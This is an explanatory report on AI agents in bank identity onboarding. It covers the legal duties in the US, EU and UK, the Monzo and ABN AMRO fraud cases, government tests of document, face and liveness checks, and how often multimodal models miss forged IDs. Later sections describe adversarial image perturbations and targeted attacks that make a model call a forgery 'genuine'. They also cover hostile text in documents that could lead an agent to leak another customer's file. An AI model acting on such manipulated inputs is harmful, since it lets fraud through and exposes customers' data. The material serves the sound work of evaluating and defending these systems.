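US law allows a bank to rely on another firm's identity checks under narrow conditions. The other firm must be a financial institution with a federal supervisor and its own anti-money-laundering programme, and it must certify each year that it performs the agreed steps. The reliance must also be reasonable. A software company that sells document checks will usually not meet these conditions, so the bank remains responsible for the vendor's results as part of its own programme. In Britain, a bank can rely on certain other regulated firms for due diligence, but it remains liable for their mistakes.

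The EU regulation is the strictest. A bank may outsource many tasks but remains "fully liable" for whatever the provider does or fails to do. It must also be able to show its supervisor that it understands the provider's approach and the rationale behind its activities. A contract that gives the bank only a score, without explaining how the provider reached it, would be hard to defend under that rule.

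The regulation bars the firm from outsourcing the decision on a customer's risk profile, the decision to accept the customer, or the approval of criteria for detecting suspicious transactions. The firm also may not outsource reports of suspicion, except to a company in the same group and country.

It isn't obvious how this applies to agents. If a vendor runs the agent and returns "accept" or "refuse", and the bank simply follows that answer, the bank has in substance outsourced the decision. If the bank runs an agent under its own policy and licenses the underlying model, as Goldman Sachs appears to be doing with Claude, the model looks more like a tool than a service provider. Many products will fall between the two, for instance because the vendor writes the agent's instructions and updates them without asking the bank. AMLA has until 10 July 2027 to issue guidelines on outsourcing, which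 is also the day the rules start to apply.

### What the records must show

A US bank must keep the customer's identifying information for five years after the account closes. It must also keep the following for five years after making each record: a description of each document it relied on, the methods and results of its other checks, and an account of how it resolved any substantive discrepancy. The description must give the document's type, number, place of issue and dates, but the rule doesn't require the bank to keep a copy.

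That was adequate when an employee had examined the original, but it is a poor basis for investigating an agent. If a bank learns a year later that a certain kind of manipulated image can mislead its model, it needs the submitted images, not just a list of passport numbers, to find out which other applicants used one.

The EU regulation requires the bank to keep copies, as well as records of its decisions with the supporting documents and justifications, including for applicants it refused. The records must be unredacted. The bank must keep them for five years after the relationship ends or after the refusal, then delete the personal data unless another law or an authority requires it to keep them longer. Records of refusals are useful because a forger who fails once may well try again with a slightly different document.

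None of this specifies what a bank should log when an agent made the judgement. The agent's written explanation may be unreliable, because a language model can give plausible reasons that didn't determine its answer. A more useful record contains the material the agent received, the searches it ran, the results, the version of the model and its instructions, and any changes the human reviewer made. An investigator can use these to reconstruct the case and run it again. The discrepancy rule in the United States also supports keeping this kind of record. If a passport and a form give different birth dates, the entry "resolved by the agent" leaves out how the discrepancy was resolved.

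### Reporting a suspicion

A failed identity check can trigger a duty to report. US banks generally have 30 calendar days from first detecting the facts to file a suspicious activity report, or up to 60 if they have no suspect. British firms must report to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable.

Under the EU regulation, the firm must promptly report suspicions to its national financial intelligence unit, the authority that receives and analyses these reports. The duty covers attempted transactions and suspicions that arise because the firm couldn't complete due diligence. A bank may therefore have to report an applicant who submits a forged passport and then disappears, even if it never opened an account. An onboarding agent that closes failed applications and never reports any would leave the bank in breach. The firm must also answer the unit's questions within five working days,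 or faster in urgent cases.

Banks also have to keep these reports secret. In the EU, staff may not tell a customer that the bank is carrying out a money-laundering analysis or has made a report. US law bars banks from disclosing a report or anything that would reveal it. According to Morrison Foerster, US agencies clarified in September 2026 that banks can still discuss the underlying facts with customers, ask about the source of funds, and explain that a restriction may relate to suspected fraud.

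An agent that writes to applicants has to stay within this boundary, and even the wording of a follow-up question can reveal too much. It is probably safest to deny any agent that corresponds with customers access to information about reports.

### Reporting a security incident

A successful adversarial input may also be a security incident, depending on what it did. Passing a forged document is normally fraud, which the firm handles under the suspicion rules. If hostile text in a document made an agent send out another customer's file, that would be a personal data breach. EU and UK data protection law requires the firm to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk.

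Separate rules require firms to report serious disruptions. US banks must notify their federal supervisor within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has materially disrupted their operations, or is reasonably likely to. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a firm must send its first notice of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

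These thresholds suit outages and intrusions. A hundred forged applications that an agent approved over six months may never cross them, because the systems kept running and nobody stole any data. Other banks using the same model would want to know about the weakness, but the incident rules don't ensure that they find out.

### When a machine may decide

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refusal to open a bank account can easily qualify. The firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest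 the outcome.

Face matching makes this harder, because the GDPR treats biometric identifiers as a special category of data. A firm can base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must have suitable safeguards in either case.

A firm can't avoid Article 22 by adding a token human review. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. An analyst who sees only the agent's summary, and not the passport image or the search results, would struggle to meet this standard.

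The EU's Court of Justice extended the reach of Article 22 in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only produced scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to an onboarding agent. If analysts nearly always follow its recommendation, a court may find that the agent made the decision, even if the bank's process chart lists the analysts as the decision-makers.

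From July 2027 the anti-money-laundering regulation adds stricter conditions. František Nonnemann, a compliance consultant, explains that they supplement the GDPR. A firm may use AI systems to reach decisions, but any decision to accept or refuse a customer, or to change the level of due diligence, must involve "meaningful human intervention". The system may process only data that the firm obtained under the regulation's due diligence rules. Customers can ask for an explanation and challenge the decision, unless the decision relates to a report of suspicion.

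The new rule makes an important change by requiring human intervention in acceptances too. People rarely invoke Article 22 against a decision in their favour, and a forger whom the agent has approved certainly won't. The change casts doubt on McKinsey's staffing model, which relies on checking a sample of cases. Sampling leaves most decisions without human involvement, so it won't satisfy a rule that covers "any decision". A bank could instead have analysts approve every case, but an analyst who approves 300 in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. The regulation doesn't specify how much time a meaningful review takes, and experiments would have to test whether reviewers catch an agent's errors under such conditions.

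Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22, and since February 2026 firms have been able to make most significant decisions by machine alone. They must tell the person about the decision and let them object, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. When a firm assesses whether human involvement was meaningful, it must consider how far profiling determined the result.

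In Britain, the old restrictions on automated decisions still apply when a decision relies even partly on special-category data. A bank can therefore automate a refusal based on an address mismatch more freely than one based on a failed face match. This distinction is strange for onboarding, where the two checks are usually part of the same decision.

US federal law has no general equivalent of these rights. Lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, but if a bank refuses someone an ordinary deposit account because of a failed identity check, that person has no general right to human review.

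### The EU AI Act leaves most identity checks out

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, with an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The list's biometric entry is aimed at remote identification and excludes verification whose sole purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

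An ordinary comparison of a selfie with a passport is therefore not high-risk. Searching for the same face in a gallery of known fraudsters is harder to classify, because the system looks for a match among many people instead of confirming one claimed identity. Its classification may depend on the Act's definition of remote identification, which concerns people who take no active part, whereas an applicant takes the selfie knowingly.

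Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts to manipulate them, and it expressly mentions inputs designed to make a model err. This is the clearest legal duty on adversarial inputs in the rules discussed here. Yet it would apply to the model that scores a loan and not to the one that accepts the borrower's passport, even though the lender can't rely on the score if the borrower is using someone else's identity.

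If a bank uses one agent to verify identity and assess creditworthiness, the credit function can bring the system into the Act's high-risk class. Separating the two functions might avoid some of the resulting duties, so the Act gives banks a small incentive to build separate systems.

Under the Act's original text, the duties for credit scoring were to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. A lender should therefore check the date in the latest consolidated text rather than in summaries of the 2024 version.

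### Guidance on agents

Guidance that addresses agents by name is recent and mostly general. In its oversight report for 2026, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, warned that agents may act without human approval, exceed their intended authority, and reason through so many steps that firms can't trace how they reached a result. All three risks apply to onboarding, but the report creates no new legal duties.

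The UK's data protection regulator stressed in a January 2026 paper on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they deploy handle personal data. Singapore's government issued a voluntary framework for agents the same month, advising organisations to limit the tools and data an agent can reach and to decide in advance where a human must approve its actions.

This advice is sensible, but it doesn't define how much testing against hostile documents is enough. A bank has to work that out from the older duties on risk assessment, internal control and outsourcing.

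### What supervisors punish in practice

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK regulator, fined the online bank Monzo £21.1 million in July 2025. Monzo had grown from about 600,000 customers in 2018 to more than 5.8 million in 2022, and its controls against financial crime had not kept up. It had accepted customers who gave implausible addresses, including Buckingham Palace and 10 Downing Street. In August 2020 the FCA barred it from opening accounts for high-risk customers, but Monzo signed up more than 34,000 of them between then and June 2022.

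The applicants typed a false address into a form, and the bank didn't check it. None of this required an adversarial image. An agent would probably recognise Buckingham Palace, which is a fair argument for using an agent. It would have more trouble with an ordinary address where the applicant doesn't live, so the bank needs an independent record to check against. The breach of the FCA's restriction is a different problem. When a regulator imposes a limit on a bank, the software that opens accounts has to enforce it, whether or not an agent classifies a customer as high-risk.

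The Dutch fine on ABN AMRO concerned existing customers. The Dutch central bank (DNB) examined how ABN AMRO had investigated high-risk customers between September 2023 and September 2024, and its decision describes five files. The case did not involve deepfakes, which feature in a separate ABN AMRO case.

DNB's *Besluit tot het opleggen van een bestuurlijke boete aan ABN AMRO Bank* (2026) describes how the bank repeatedly detected unusual payments and asked questions, but then gave the answers decisive weight without checking them against verifiable data. One customer, a seller of used printing machines, stopped trading with Russia after the sanctions and sold more to countries associated with sanctions evasion. The company attributed the change to economic developments and said it had its buyers declare the final users. ABN AMRO found this plausible and rated the risk as medium, although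 the documents were incomplete.

In another file, the bank was inclined to rate a wealthy customer's risk as unacceptable, a rating that leads it to end the relationship. Someone connected to the customer then sent a brief explanation of where the money came from, with no supporting documents. The bank lowered the rating to medium based on that explanation and a general statement about tax transparency.

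Sometimes the bank reached the right conclusion too slowly. A man who had previously lived mainly on welfare benefits received about €300,000 from his own recently founded company and withdrew it in cash before the bank investigated. Nearly €200,000 more arrived during the investigation. Even after the bank had judged the risk unacceptable, he withdrew another €70,000 over at least three weeks. The bank also failed to promptly report the transactions it had identified as unusual.

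DNB's standard scale would have capped the fine at €5 million, which DNB considered too little for ABN AMRO, a bank with €8.7 billion in annual revenue. DNB set the fine at €10 million instead, then took off 15 percent because the bank accepted the findings and agreed not to appeal. The final €8.5 million was only about a tenth of one percent of the bank's annual revenue. Repairing a bank's controls can easily cost more, so the fine alone is a weak measure of the deterrent.

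In these investigations, people at ABN AMRO read a customer's explanation, found it coherent and gave it more weight than the missing documents. Language models are also good at judging whether an explanation is coherent, and applicants can use them to write better explanations. If a bank asks an agent whether a customer's reply resolves an alert, the agent may make the same mistake faster. To meet DNB's standard, the agent would have to look for evidence outside the reply, such as a shipping record or a buyer's registration, and leave the alert open if it finds none.

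## How well do specialised systems detect false documents and faces?

When an applicant uploads a passport photo and a selfie, specialised programs usually examine them first: a document classifier, a face matcher and a liveness check. Each produces a score, and the bank or its vendor decides which scores pass. In the latest US government tests, most face matchers worked well, liveness checks varied greatly between vendors, and most document checks did badly. General multimodal models can also examine these images, but they have their own weaknesses.

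### How a picture becomes a score

Developers train a document classifier on images of genuine and forged documents. The classifier learns which patterns separate the two groups, such as a typeface that the issuing country doesn't use, or a portrait that is grainier or smoother than the page around it. It then gives each new image a score, commonly between 0 and 1. Many products combine several classifiers with fixed rules, such as the check digit test. An image can lose some of the evidence of forgery before it reaches the classifier. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on identity document fraud, notes that resizing and recompressing an image can alter the traces that detectors look for.

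A face matcher converts each face into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding. During training, the developer adjusts the program until two photos of one person produce similar lists and photos of different people don't. To compare a selfie with a passport portrait, the matcher then measures how closely the two lists, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction. A common measure is the cosine similarity:

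s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Two identical images score 1, but genuine pairs score lower because the portrait may be ten years old and have security printing across it.

A liveness check works much like a document classifier, but is trained on images of live faces and attacks. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes passive checks, which judge a picture or video the applicant has already taken, from active checks, which ask the applicant to blink or move their head. An active check can also test whether the response came at the right moment. Some devices add hardware such as a depth sensor or infrared light.

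None of these scores is a probability. A document score of 0.95 doesn't mean a 95 percent chance that the document is genuine, because that chance also depends on how many forgeries the bank receives. The score only ranks images from more to less suspicious, so somebody has to choose a threshold *t*. For a face matcher, the two error rates at that threshold are:

- false match rate: the share of pairs of different people with s ≥ t
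- false non-match rate: the share of pairs of the same person with s < t

If the bank raises the threshold *t*, the false match rate falls and the false non-match rate rises. Many users start from the false match rate that their policy allows and look up the threshold that produces it. NIST (2026) publishes report cards for individual algorithms that plot both rates against the threshold for this purpose. The lookup works only if the bank's images resemble the test images, and NIST warns that at a fixed threshold the false non-match rate varies with photo quality and ageing. In an earlier round of US government trials, most systems had trouble setting a threshold that achieved the intended rate, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*.

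Each field has its own names for the two errors.

| Check | Fraud that passes | Honest applicant who fails |
|---|---|---|
| Document | False accept rate | False reject rate |
| Face match | False match rate | False non-match rate |
| Liveness | Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) | Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) |
| Morph detection | Morphing attack classification error rate (MACER) | Bona fide sample classification error rate (BSCER) |

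### Presentation attacks and video injection

In a presentation attack, the fraudster shows the camera something false, such as a mask, a printed photo or a screen. In video injection, the fraudster bypasses the camera and feeds false images directly into the software. This is different from prompt injection. According to *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), software on personal devices can't readily tell a virtual camera from a real one.

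A photographed screen has reflections, a visible grid or an odd flatness that a liveness check can learn to recognise. An injected image may have none of these, so the defence must also establish whether the image came from the phone's camera. Kévin Carta, director of the testing firm CLR Labs, said that the best liveness systems easily spot a screen and that this gives attackers a reason to bypass the camera, according to Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard*. A bank that improves only its defences against presentation attacks, such as photographed screens, may therefore see more injection attacks.

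ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard for testing presentation attack detection, defines two error rates. APCER is the share of attacks that the system classifies as genuine, and BPCER is the share of genuine attempts that it classifies as attacks. A separate document, CEN/TS 18099, covers video injection and was published by the European standards body CEN (2024) in November 2024. Laboratories that apply it test whether the system detects injected data and whether it still classifies legitimate users correctly. They do not test presentation attacks, so passing one standard does not show that a system can detect the other type of attack. CEN/TS 18099 also does not cover evaluating cryptographic mechanisms such as secure hardware in the phone, although such hardware could be a good way to prove where an image came from.

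Testing for injection is still new. The laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the European specification only in June 2026, and an ISO/IEC standard should follow in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). In Biometric Update's *Fraud evolved*, Allgrove of the testing laboratory Ingenium describes presentation attack detection as "fairly mature" and injection as the industry's main fear for 2026, though Ingenium has a commercial interest in that fear because it sells injection tests. Allgrove also points out that fraudsters can inject the document image as well as the selfie, so a bank that protects only the selfie camera is still vulnerable through the document upload.

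### Document checks in the Homeland Security trials

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested document checks, face matching and liveness separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, a set of trials in Maryland. The results identify systems only by number, though several vendors have since announced which one was theirs.

DHS tested seven document checks. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), a webinar announcement from one of the vendors, reports that the test set had more than 2,000 documents from 24 US states. A DHS investigations laboratory helped supply the forgeries. DHS set its threshold for a high-performing system at 10 percent for each error rate, which is lenient, since a system could accept almost one forgery in ten and still meet it. Five of the seven still accepted too many forgeries, and four rejected too many genuine documents, according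 to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

One system rejected more than 97 percent of the genuine documents but accepted more than 10 percent of the forgeries. This is worse than random guessing, which would accept both at the same rate on average, because the system was more likely to accept a forgery than a genuine document. The extreme result is probably due to a faulty setup, but a bank could also buy a system with a faulty setup.

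Another system rejected only 0.6 percent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 percent of forgeries, a weakness that a bank would miss if it measured only customer convenience. If a forger submitted five different fakes and the outcomes were independent, at least one would pass about half the time (1 − 0.862⁵ ≈ 0.52). A bank that uses such a system needs to limit repeated attempts and recognise when they come from the same person.

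The best system did far better. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* reports a false accept rate of 0.88 percent, a false reject rate of 3.15 percent and no system errors for its product. These are a vendor's figures, but they fit what Biometric Update reported about the only system that met all three thresholds. Good document checking is possible, at least for American state documents. A bank with customers from dozens of countries can't assume the same rates, since its vendor may have seen few examples of some countries' documents.

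A good face match doesn't make up for a poor document check, since a forger can put their own portrait on the false document.

Academic detectors also have trouble with documents. A 2025 competition on detecting fake identity cards evaluated 74 models from 20 teams, according to Biometric Update's *PAD for ID cards improving gradually* (2025). The results suggested that such fakes were still hard to detect.

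### Face matching is the strongest component

A face matching algorithm can rank far from the top of NIST's ongoing evaluation and still be very accurate on photos taken at border crossings. NIST has tested more than 350 algorithms, and one newcomer ranked 112th on these photos. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, it failed to match 1.08 percent of genuine pairs at a threshold that wrongly matched only one pair of strangers in a million.

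DHS tested a task closer to onboarding, in which the system compares a smartphone selfie with the portrait on an identity document. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that the trial involved 1,632 volunteers and 16 vendors. Ten systems met all the minimum thresholds, and five also met the stricter goals. Three failed to match more than half of the genuine pairs. Yevgeniy Sirotin, a scientist at the test site, said that some products had trouble even cropping the portrait out of the document image, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. A laboratory ranking of matching algorithms won't reveal such a fault, so a bank should test the whole product on the phones and documents its customers use.

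The usual false match rates also flatter these systems, because they come largely from random pairs of strangers, whereas the buyer of a stolen passport can pick a lookalike's. When DHS paired volunteers with demographically similar impostors, the median system's false match rate rose elevenfold. For a system that normally accepts one impostor in 10,000, that would mean about one in 900, and only seven of the 16 systems kept the rate acceptable. Deliberately chosen lookalikes could do better still. The vendor Paravision reports that its system stayed below one in 10,000 even for similar impostors, which would make this a solvable problem for a bank that selects its matcher carefully. (Error rates also differ between groups of honest applicants.)

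Matchers have made much less progress against morphs, which are blended portraits that resemble two people. NIST's *FATE MORPH* measures the share of morphs that match both contributors when the matcher's threshold is set to accept one ordinary impostor in 10,000. Biometric Update reported that Mei Ngan showed results for five leading developers at a workshop in May 2026. Their matchers' miss rates on ordinary photos had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen little if at all. This is probably because matchers have to tolerate ageing, poor lighting and new haircuts, and that tolerance also lets them accept morphs. Ngan's team hopes that morphing will become less of a problem if developers build matchers that can tell twins apart, since this requires finer facial detail.

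Dedicated morph detectors are improving, but the share of morphs they catch depends on how many false alarms are allowed. The detector that caught about 72 percent of morphs at a setting of ten false alarms per 1,000 genuine photos would catch fewer at the setting in NIST's public comparison, which allows only three. A bank that expects few morphs would probably accept missing more of them to reduce false alarms.

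### Liveness checks

DHS tested 18 liveness products for the Rally. The table shows how many systems in each track met the minimum thresholds for the two kinds of error, and how many met every threshold, including those for speed and reliability. The liveness figures come from Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*.

| Track | Systems | Stopped enough fraud | Passed enough honest users | Met every threshold |
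|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Face matching | 16 | At least 10 | At least 10 | 10 |
| Active liveness | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Passive liveness | 12 | 1 | 8 | 1 |

Eight of the 12 passive systems were convenient enough for honest users, but only one of them stopped enough attacks. Vendors may have put convenience ahead of security because a bank notices inconvenienced customers at once but may not notice weak security for years. The active systems tended to favour security over convenience, but six products are too few to support a general rule.

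The best passive system missed 1.7 percent of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5 percent of honest users and took 2.3 seconds. The only active system that met every threshold missed 3.3 percent of attacks, rejected 4.8 percent of honest users and took 23 seconds on average. Another active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6 percent of honest users. Even if a system stops all *n* independent attacks in a test, its true miss rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, or 1 percent after 300 attacks.

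Performance depends heavily on lighting and the phone used. For the DHS-sponsored study, Howard and colleagues photographed 634 volunteers in September 2024 on three smartphone models and ran the images through nine commercial passive systems. The vendors had set their products to reject 1 percent of honest users, and the researchers checked whether each system's worst result across the three phones stayed below 3 percent.

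Seven of the nine systems managed this under office lighting, with a staff member guiding each volunteer. Four did when volunteers used an app that took the selfie automatically, and only one did in near darkness. One system rejected nobody in the office setting, but in low light it rejected 66 percent of honest users on one phone and 4 percent on another. For a typical system, the researchers' statistical model predicts a rejection rate of 1.4 percent in the office setting, 2.8 percent with automatic capture and 5.4 percent in low light.

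The automatic setup is the closest to real onboarding, so its results are probably the most relevant to a bank. But they don't isolate the effect of automation, because the lighting was also warmer and came more from the front. The study included no attacks, so it is only indirectly relevant to fraud. If a bank's customers keep failing at night, the bank may loosen the threshold for everyone, and the system will then miss more attacks in good light as well.

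Ngan and colleagues at NIST ran the largest public test with attacks, which is now three years old. They tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on roughly 20,000 attack attempts and 21,000 honest images. They reported the share of attacks an algorithm missed when set to reject 1 percent of honest images, and the share of honest images it rejected when set to miss 1 percent of attacks. NIST recommends the second setting where fraud is expensive, such as when controlling access to a bank account.

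Several algorithms caught nearly all attacks that used printed photos or screens. They relied partly on clues around the face, and every algorithm made more errors when the images contained fewer of these clues. The best algorithm also caught flexible silicone masks almost perfectly, though the test had only 207 images of them. NIST didn't disclose what the attacks were that most developers' algorithms handled poorly. Against one of them, the best algorithm missed 13 percent of attacks while rejecting 1 percent of genuine images. To miss only 1 percent of attacks, even the algorithm that did best on that measure would have had to reject 20 percent of genuine images. A bank could hardly refuse one honest applicant in five, so it would have to accept more of this kind of fraud or add a different check.

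Adding a second or third algorithm improves detection. When NIST summed the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms on the same image, the combination beat the best single algorithm in every category of impersonation, evidently because the algorithms made partly different mistakes. Many algorithms also did better with video than with a single still, so a bank has reason to ask for a few seconds of movement.

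### Face-swapping software

NIST excluded video injection from its test. The Rally's published error rates are for presentation attacks, so good liveness scores there are not evidence that a system can detect injected face swaps.

The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) assesses 17 face-swapping tools and finds most of them imperfect, with typical flaws including delayed responses to prompts, lighting that doesn't match the scene and unnatural movement. A minority could swap faces in real time, and the assessment considers the risk highest when someone combines such a tool with video injection. The researchers relied on the tools' documentation and websites and didn't test the tools directly. They collected the material between July 2024 and April 2025, so the flaws may have become rarer since.

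The Forum advises identity-check companies to invest in detecting injection as well as fake faces, and banks to stress-test their checks regularly. A bank should run those tests on its own system, because published accuracy figures may not apply to it. NIST's *GenAI* programme, which evaluates deepfake detectors for forensic use, cites a 45 to 50 percent drop in performance when detectors move from academic tests to actual use.

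### Forty-seven accounts at ABN AMRO

In June 2026 an Amsterdam court sentenced a 34-year-old man to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, for using manipulated face images to open bank accounts in other people's names. He opened 47 accounts at ABN AMRO in 2025, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), a repost of a report by the Dutch broadcaster NOS. Reports from the March hearing put the number at 46. The court also ordered him to pay the bank more than €13,000, according to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). Prosecutors had requested the same prison term but a payment of €6,240.

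ABN AMRO asked applicants for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. According to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, a man submitted doctored images of his own face. The identity documents belonged to real people. Some came from social media, and others came from people who had answered an online advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent copies because the advertiser asked for them "for verification".

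The bank discovered the fraud because one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie showing a man's face. It then investigated and found the rest. In court the man denied knowing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that somebody else had taken over his computer remotely and produced the images. But several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts.

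The reports describe an automated identity check and don't mention an AI agent, so the case doesn't show how well agents resist deception. The reports also don't specify whether he showed the altered images to a camera or injected them, or whether the mismatched application had passed the face comparison before anyone noticed it, so nobody outside the bank can tell whether the matcher, the liveness check or both failed.

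The case does show that one person got past the same bank's check dozens of times. A check that scores each application separately cannot detect such a pattern. Comparing new selfies with earlier ones might have helped, though the manipulation would have made the faces look different. The transfers were a better clue, because the bank could find them in its own payment records without comparing faces.

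## Can an uploaded image mislead the AI model that examines it?

An uploaded image can mislead a multimodal model even when it contains no text instructing the model. The model may miss an ordinary forgery that a better check would catch, and recent tests show that general models miss many forgeries. Someone may also alter an image so that the model misreads it while a person sees nothing wrong. Researchers have fooled document-reading models this way, but with a degree of access that a bank applicant would rarely have.

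### General models and specialised detectors

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* includes a test on identity cards. The researchers printed 140 forged cards on plastic, photographed each with four devices, and added 136 photos of genuine documents. On 1 June 2026 they asked four general models, two from OpenAI and two from Google, to judge each image and state their confidence. GPT-5 accepted 37 percent of the photos of forged cards and rejected 6 percent of the photos of genuine documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 24 percent of the forgery photos and rejected 18 percent of the genuine ones.

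If 100 of 10,000 applicants used such forgeries, GPT-5 would accept 37 of them and reject about 580 honest people. A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. To accept only 1 percent of the forged cards, GPT-5 would have had to reject 78 percent of the genuine documents. (The published acceptance rates for forged cards are identical for GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 Mini, to two decimal places, so one of them may be a copying error.)

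Five publicly available specialised detectors did worse on the same images. They accepted between 25 and 32 percent of the forged cards and rejected between 32 and 82 percent of the genuine documents. In *Detecting Text Manipulation in Images using Vision Language Models*, Vidit, Korshunov and colleagues (2025) also found that a general model did better than specialised detectors. They used 1,572 photos of fictional identity cards, half of them with digitally altered text, and scored each system from 0 to 1 on a measure that counts both missed alterations and false alarms. GPT-4o scored 0.85 and the best specialised detector 0.71. Two detectors that other researchers had adapted from multimodal models to spot edited images scored 0.51 and 0.34, probably because their training images contained few text edits.

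A specialised model has the advantage when its developers trained it on the kind of forgery it will face. *TextShield-R1* (Qu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of about 91,000 images of documents, street scenes with text, and ID-style cards, about half of them real. Each model had to classify an image as real, partly altered or entirely generated. GPT-4o was right 51.7 percent of the time. Always answering "real" would score about the same if the test images have the same mix as the whole collection. The researchers' own model, trained on other images from the collection, reached 88.1 percent. The small open model they started from improved from 42.6 to 79.1 percent after ordinary training on the same images, so most of the gain came from the training data. On styles of image absent from the training set, the finished model fell to 72.9 percent, compared with 53.4 percent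 for GPT-4o.

GPT-5's lead over public research detectors is therefore a poor reason to drop a commercial document check. The best product in the Homeland Security trials accepted fewer than 1 percent of the forgeries, although it was tested on American state documents and a different set of fakes.

### Why general models miss so much

General-purpose models usually err by accepting fake images as real. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 authentic photos of the kind that people submit in civil disputes, including receipts, and used six image generators to make a fake counterpart of each for *Can You Trust What You See?*. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL accepted every authentic photo, but identified an average of only 5.9 percent of the images from one of the two strongest generators as fake.

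Somewhat newer models did better on a larger set of images but showed the same bias. *TextFake* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested three general models and 14 specialised detectors on 20,000 images full of text, half of them AI-generated. Four-fifths of the images were screenshots and the rest were paper documents, so the results apply only loosely to passports.

| Model | Real images it recognised | Fakes it caught |
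|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93% | 55% |
| Best specialised detector | 83% | 76% |

None of the 17 got more than 80 percent of all images right. In a pilot with mostly honest applicants, a model that labels almost every image genuine would still look accurate.

Part of the cause is that developers mostly train general models to recognise what an image shows, whereas the evidence of an altered birth date may be a slightly jagged edge around one digit. Fine detail therefore matters a great deal. When Vidit and colleagues gave GPT-4o images shrunk to 512 pixels on the longest side, its score fell from 0.85 to 0.62. The model also did better with more detailed instructions about what to look for.

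Even when a general model correctly calls a document altered, it may mark the wrong place. In the test by Qu and colleagues, the area that GPT-4o marked overlapped the altered text by 0.5 percent on average. An analyst who checks only the field the agent flags would usually be examining unaltered text.

Large amounts of text also seem to make the task harder. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 correctly judged 90.5 percent of the images with the least text and 72.5 percent of those with the most. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) offer a partial explanation in *Beyond Natural Images*. They tested nine specialised detectors on AI-made documents, and the best averaged 70.2 percent accuracy. For most of the detectors they examined, dense text held more evidence of forgery than blank background, but it also shifted the scores, so the usual threshold no longer fitted. A developer can reset a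 detector's threshold for documents, but a bank can't make that adjustment if a general model gives it only the word "real" or "fake".

Having a second general model check the image may add little. Tan and colleagues found strongly correlated errors across the four models they tested, so an image that got past one often got past the others.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since these tests, so the results, especially those for GPT-4o, are now mostly of historical interest. Newer models may well catch more of the same forgeries, but image generators have been improving too, so a bank needs to test its current model on current forgeries and repeat the test when either changes.

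### Changes that only the model notices

In an adversarial example, the change to the image is too small for a person to notice but large enough to change the model's answer. Let *x* be the original image, written as a list of pixel values, and let *f(x)* be the model's answer. Adding a small change δ gives the image *x* + δ, which is an adversarial example if

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*, and *f(x* + δ*)* ≠ *f(x)*

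The bound ε is the most that any pixel value may change, and researchers set it low enough that the two images look the same. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) gives a more general definition that also covers sound and text. It distinguishes untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, from targeted attacks, which aim for a particular one. A fraudster would usually want a targeted attack that produces an answer such as "genuine", because an untargeted one might only get the application sent to an analyst.

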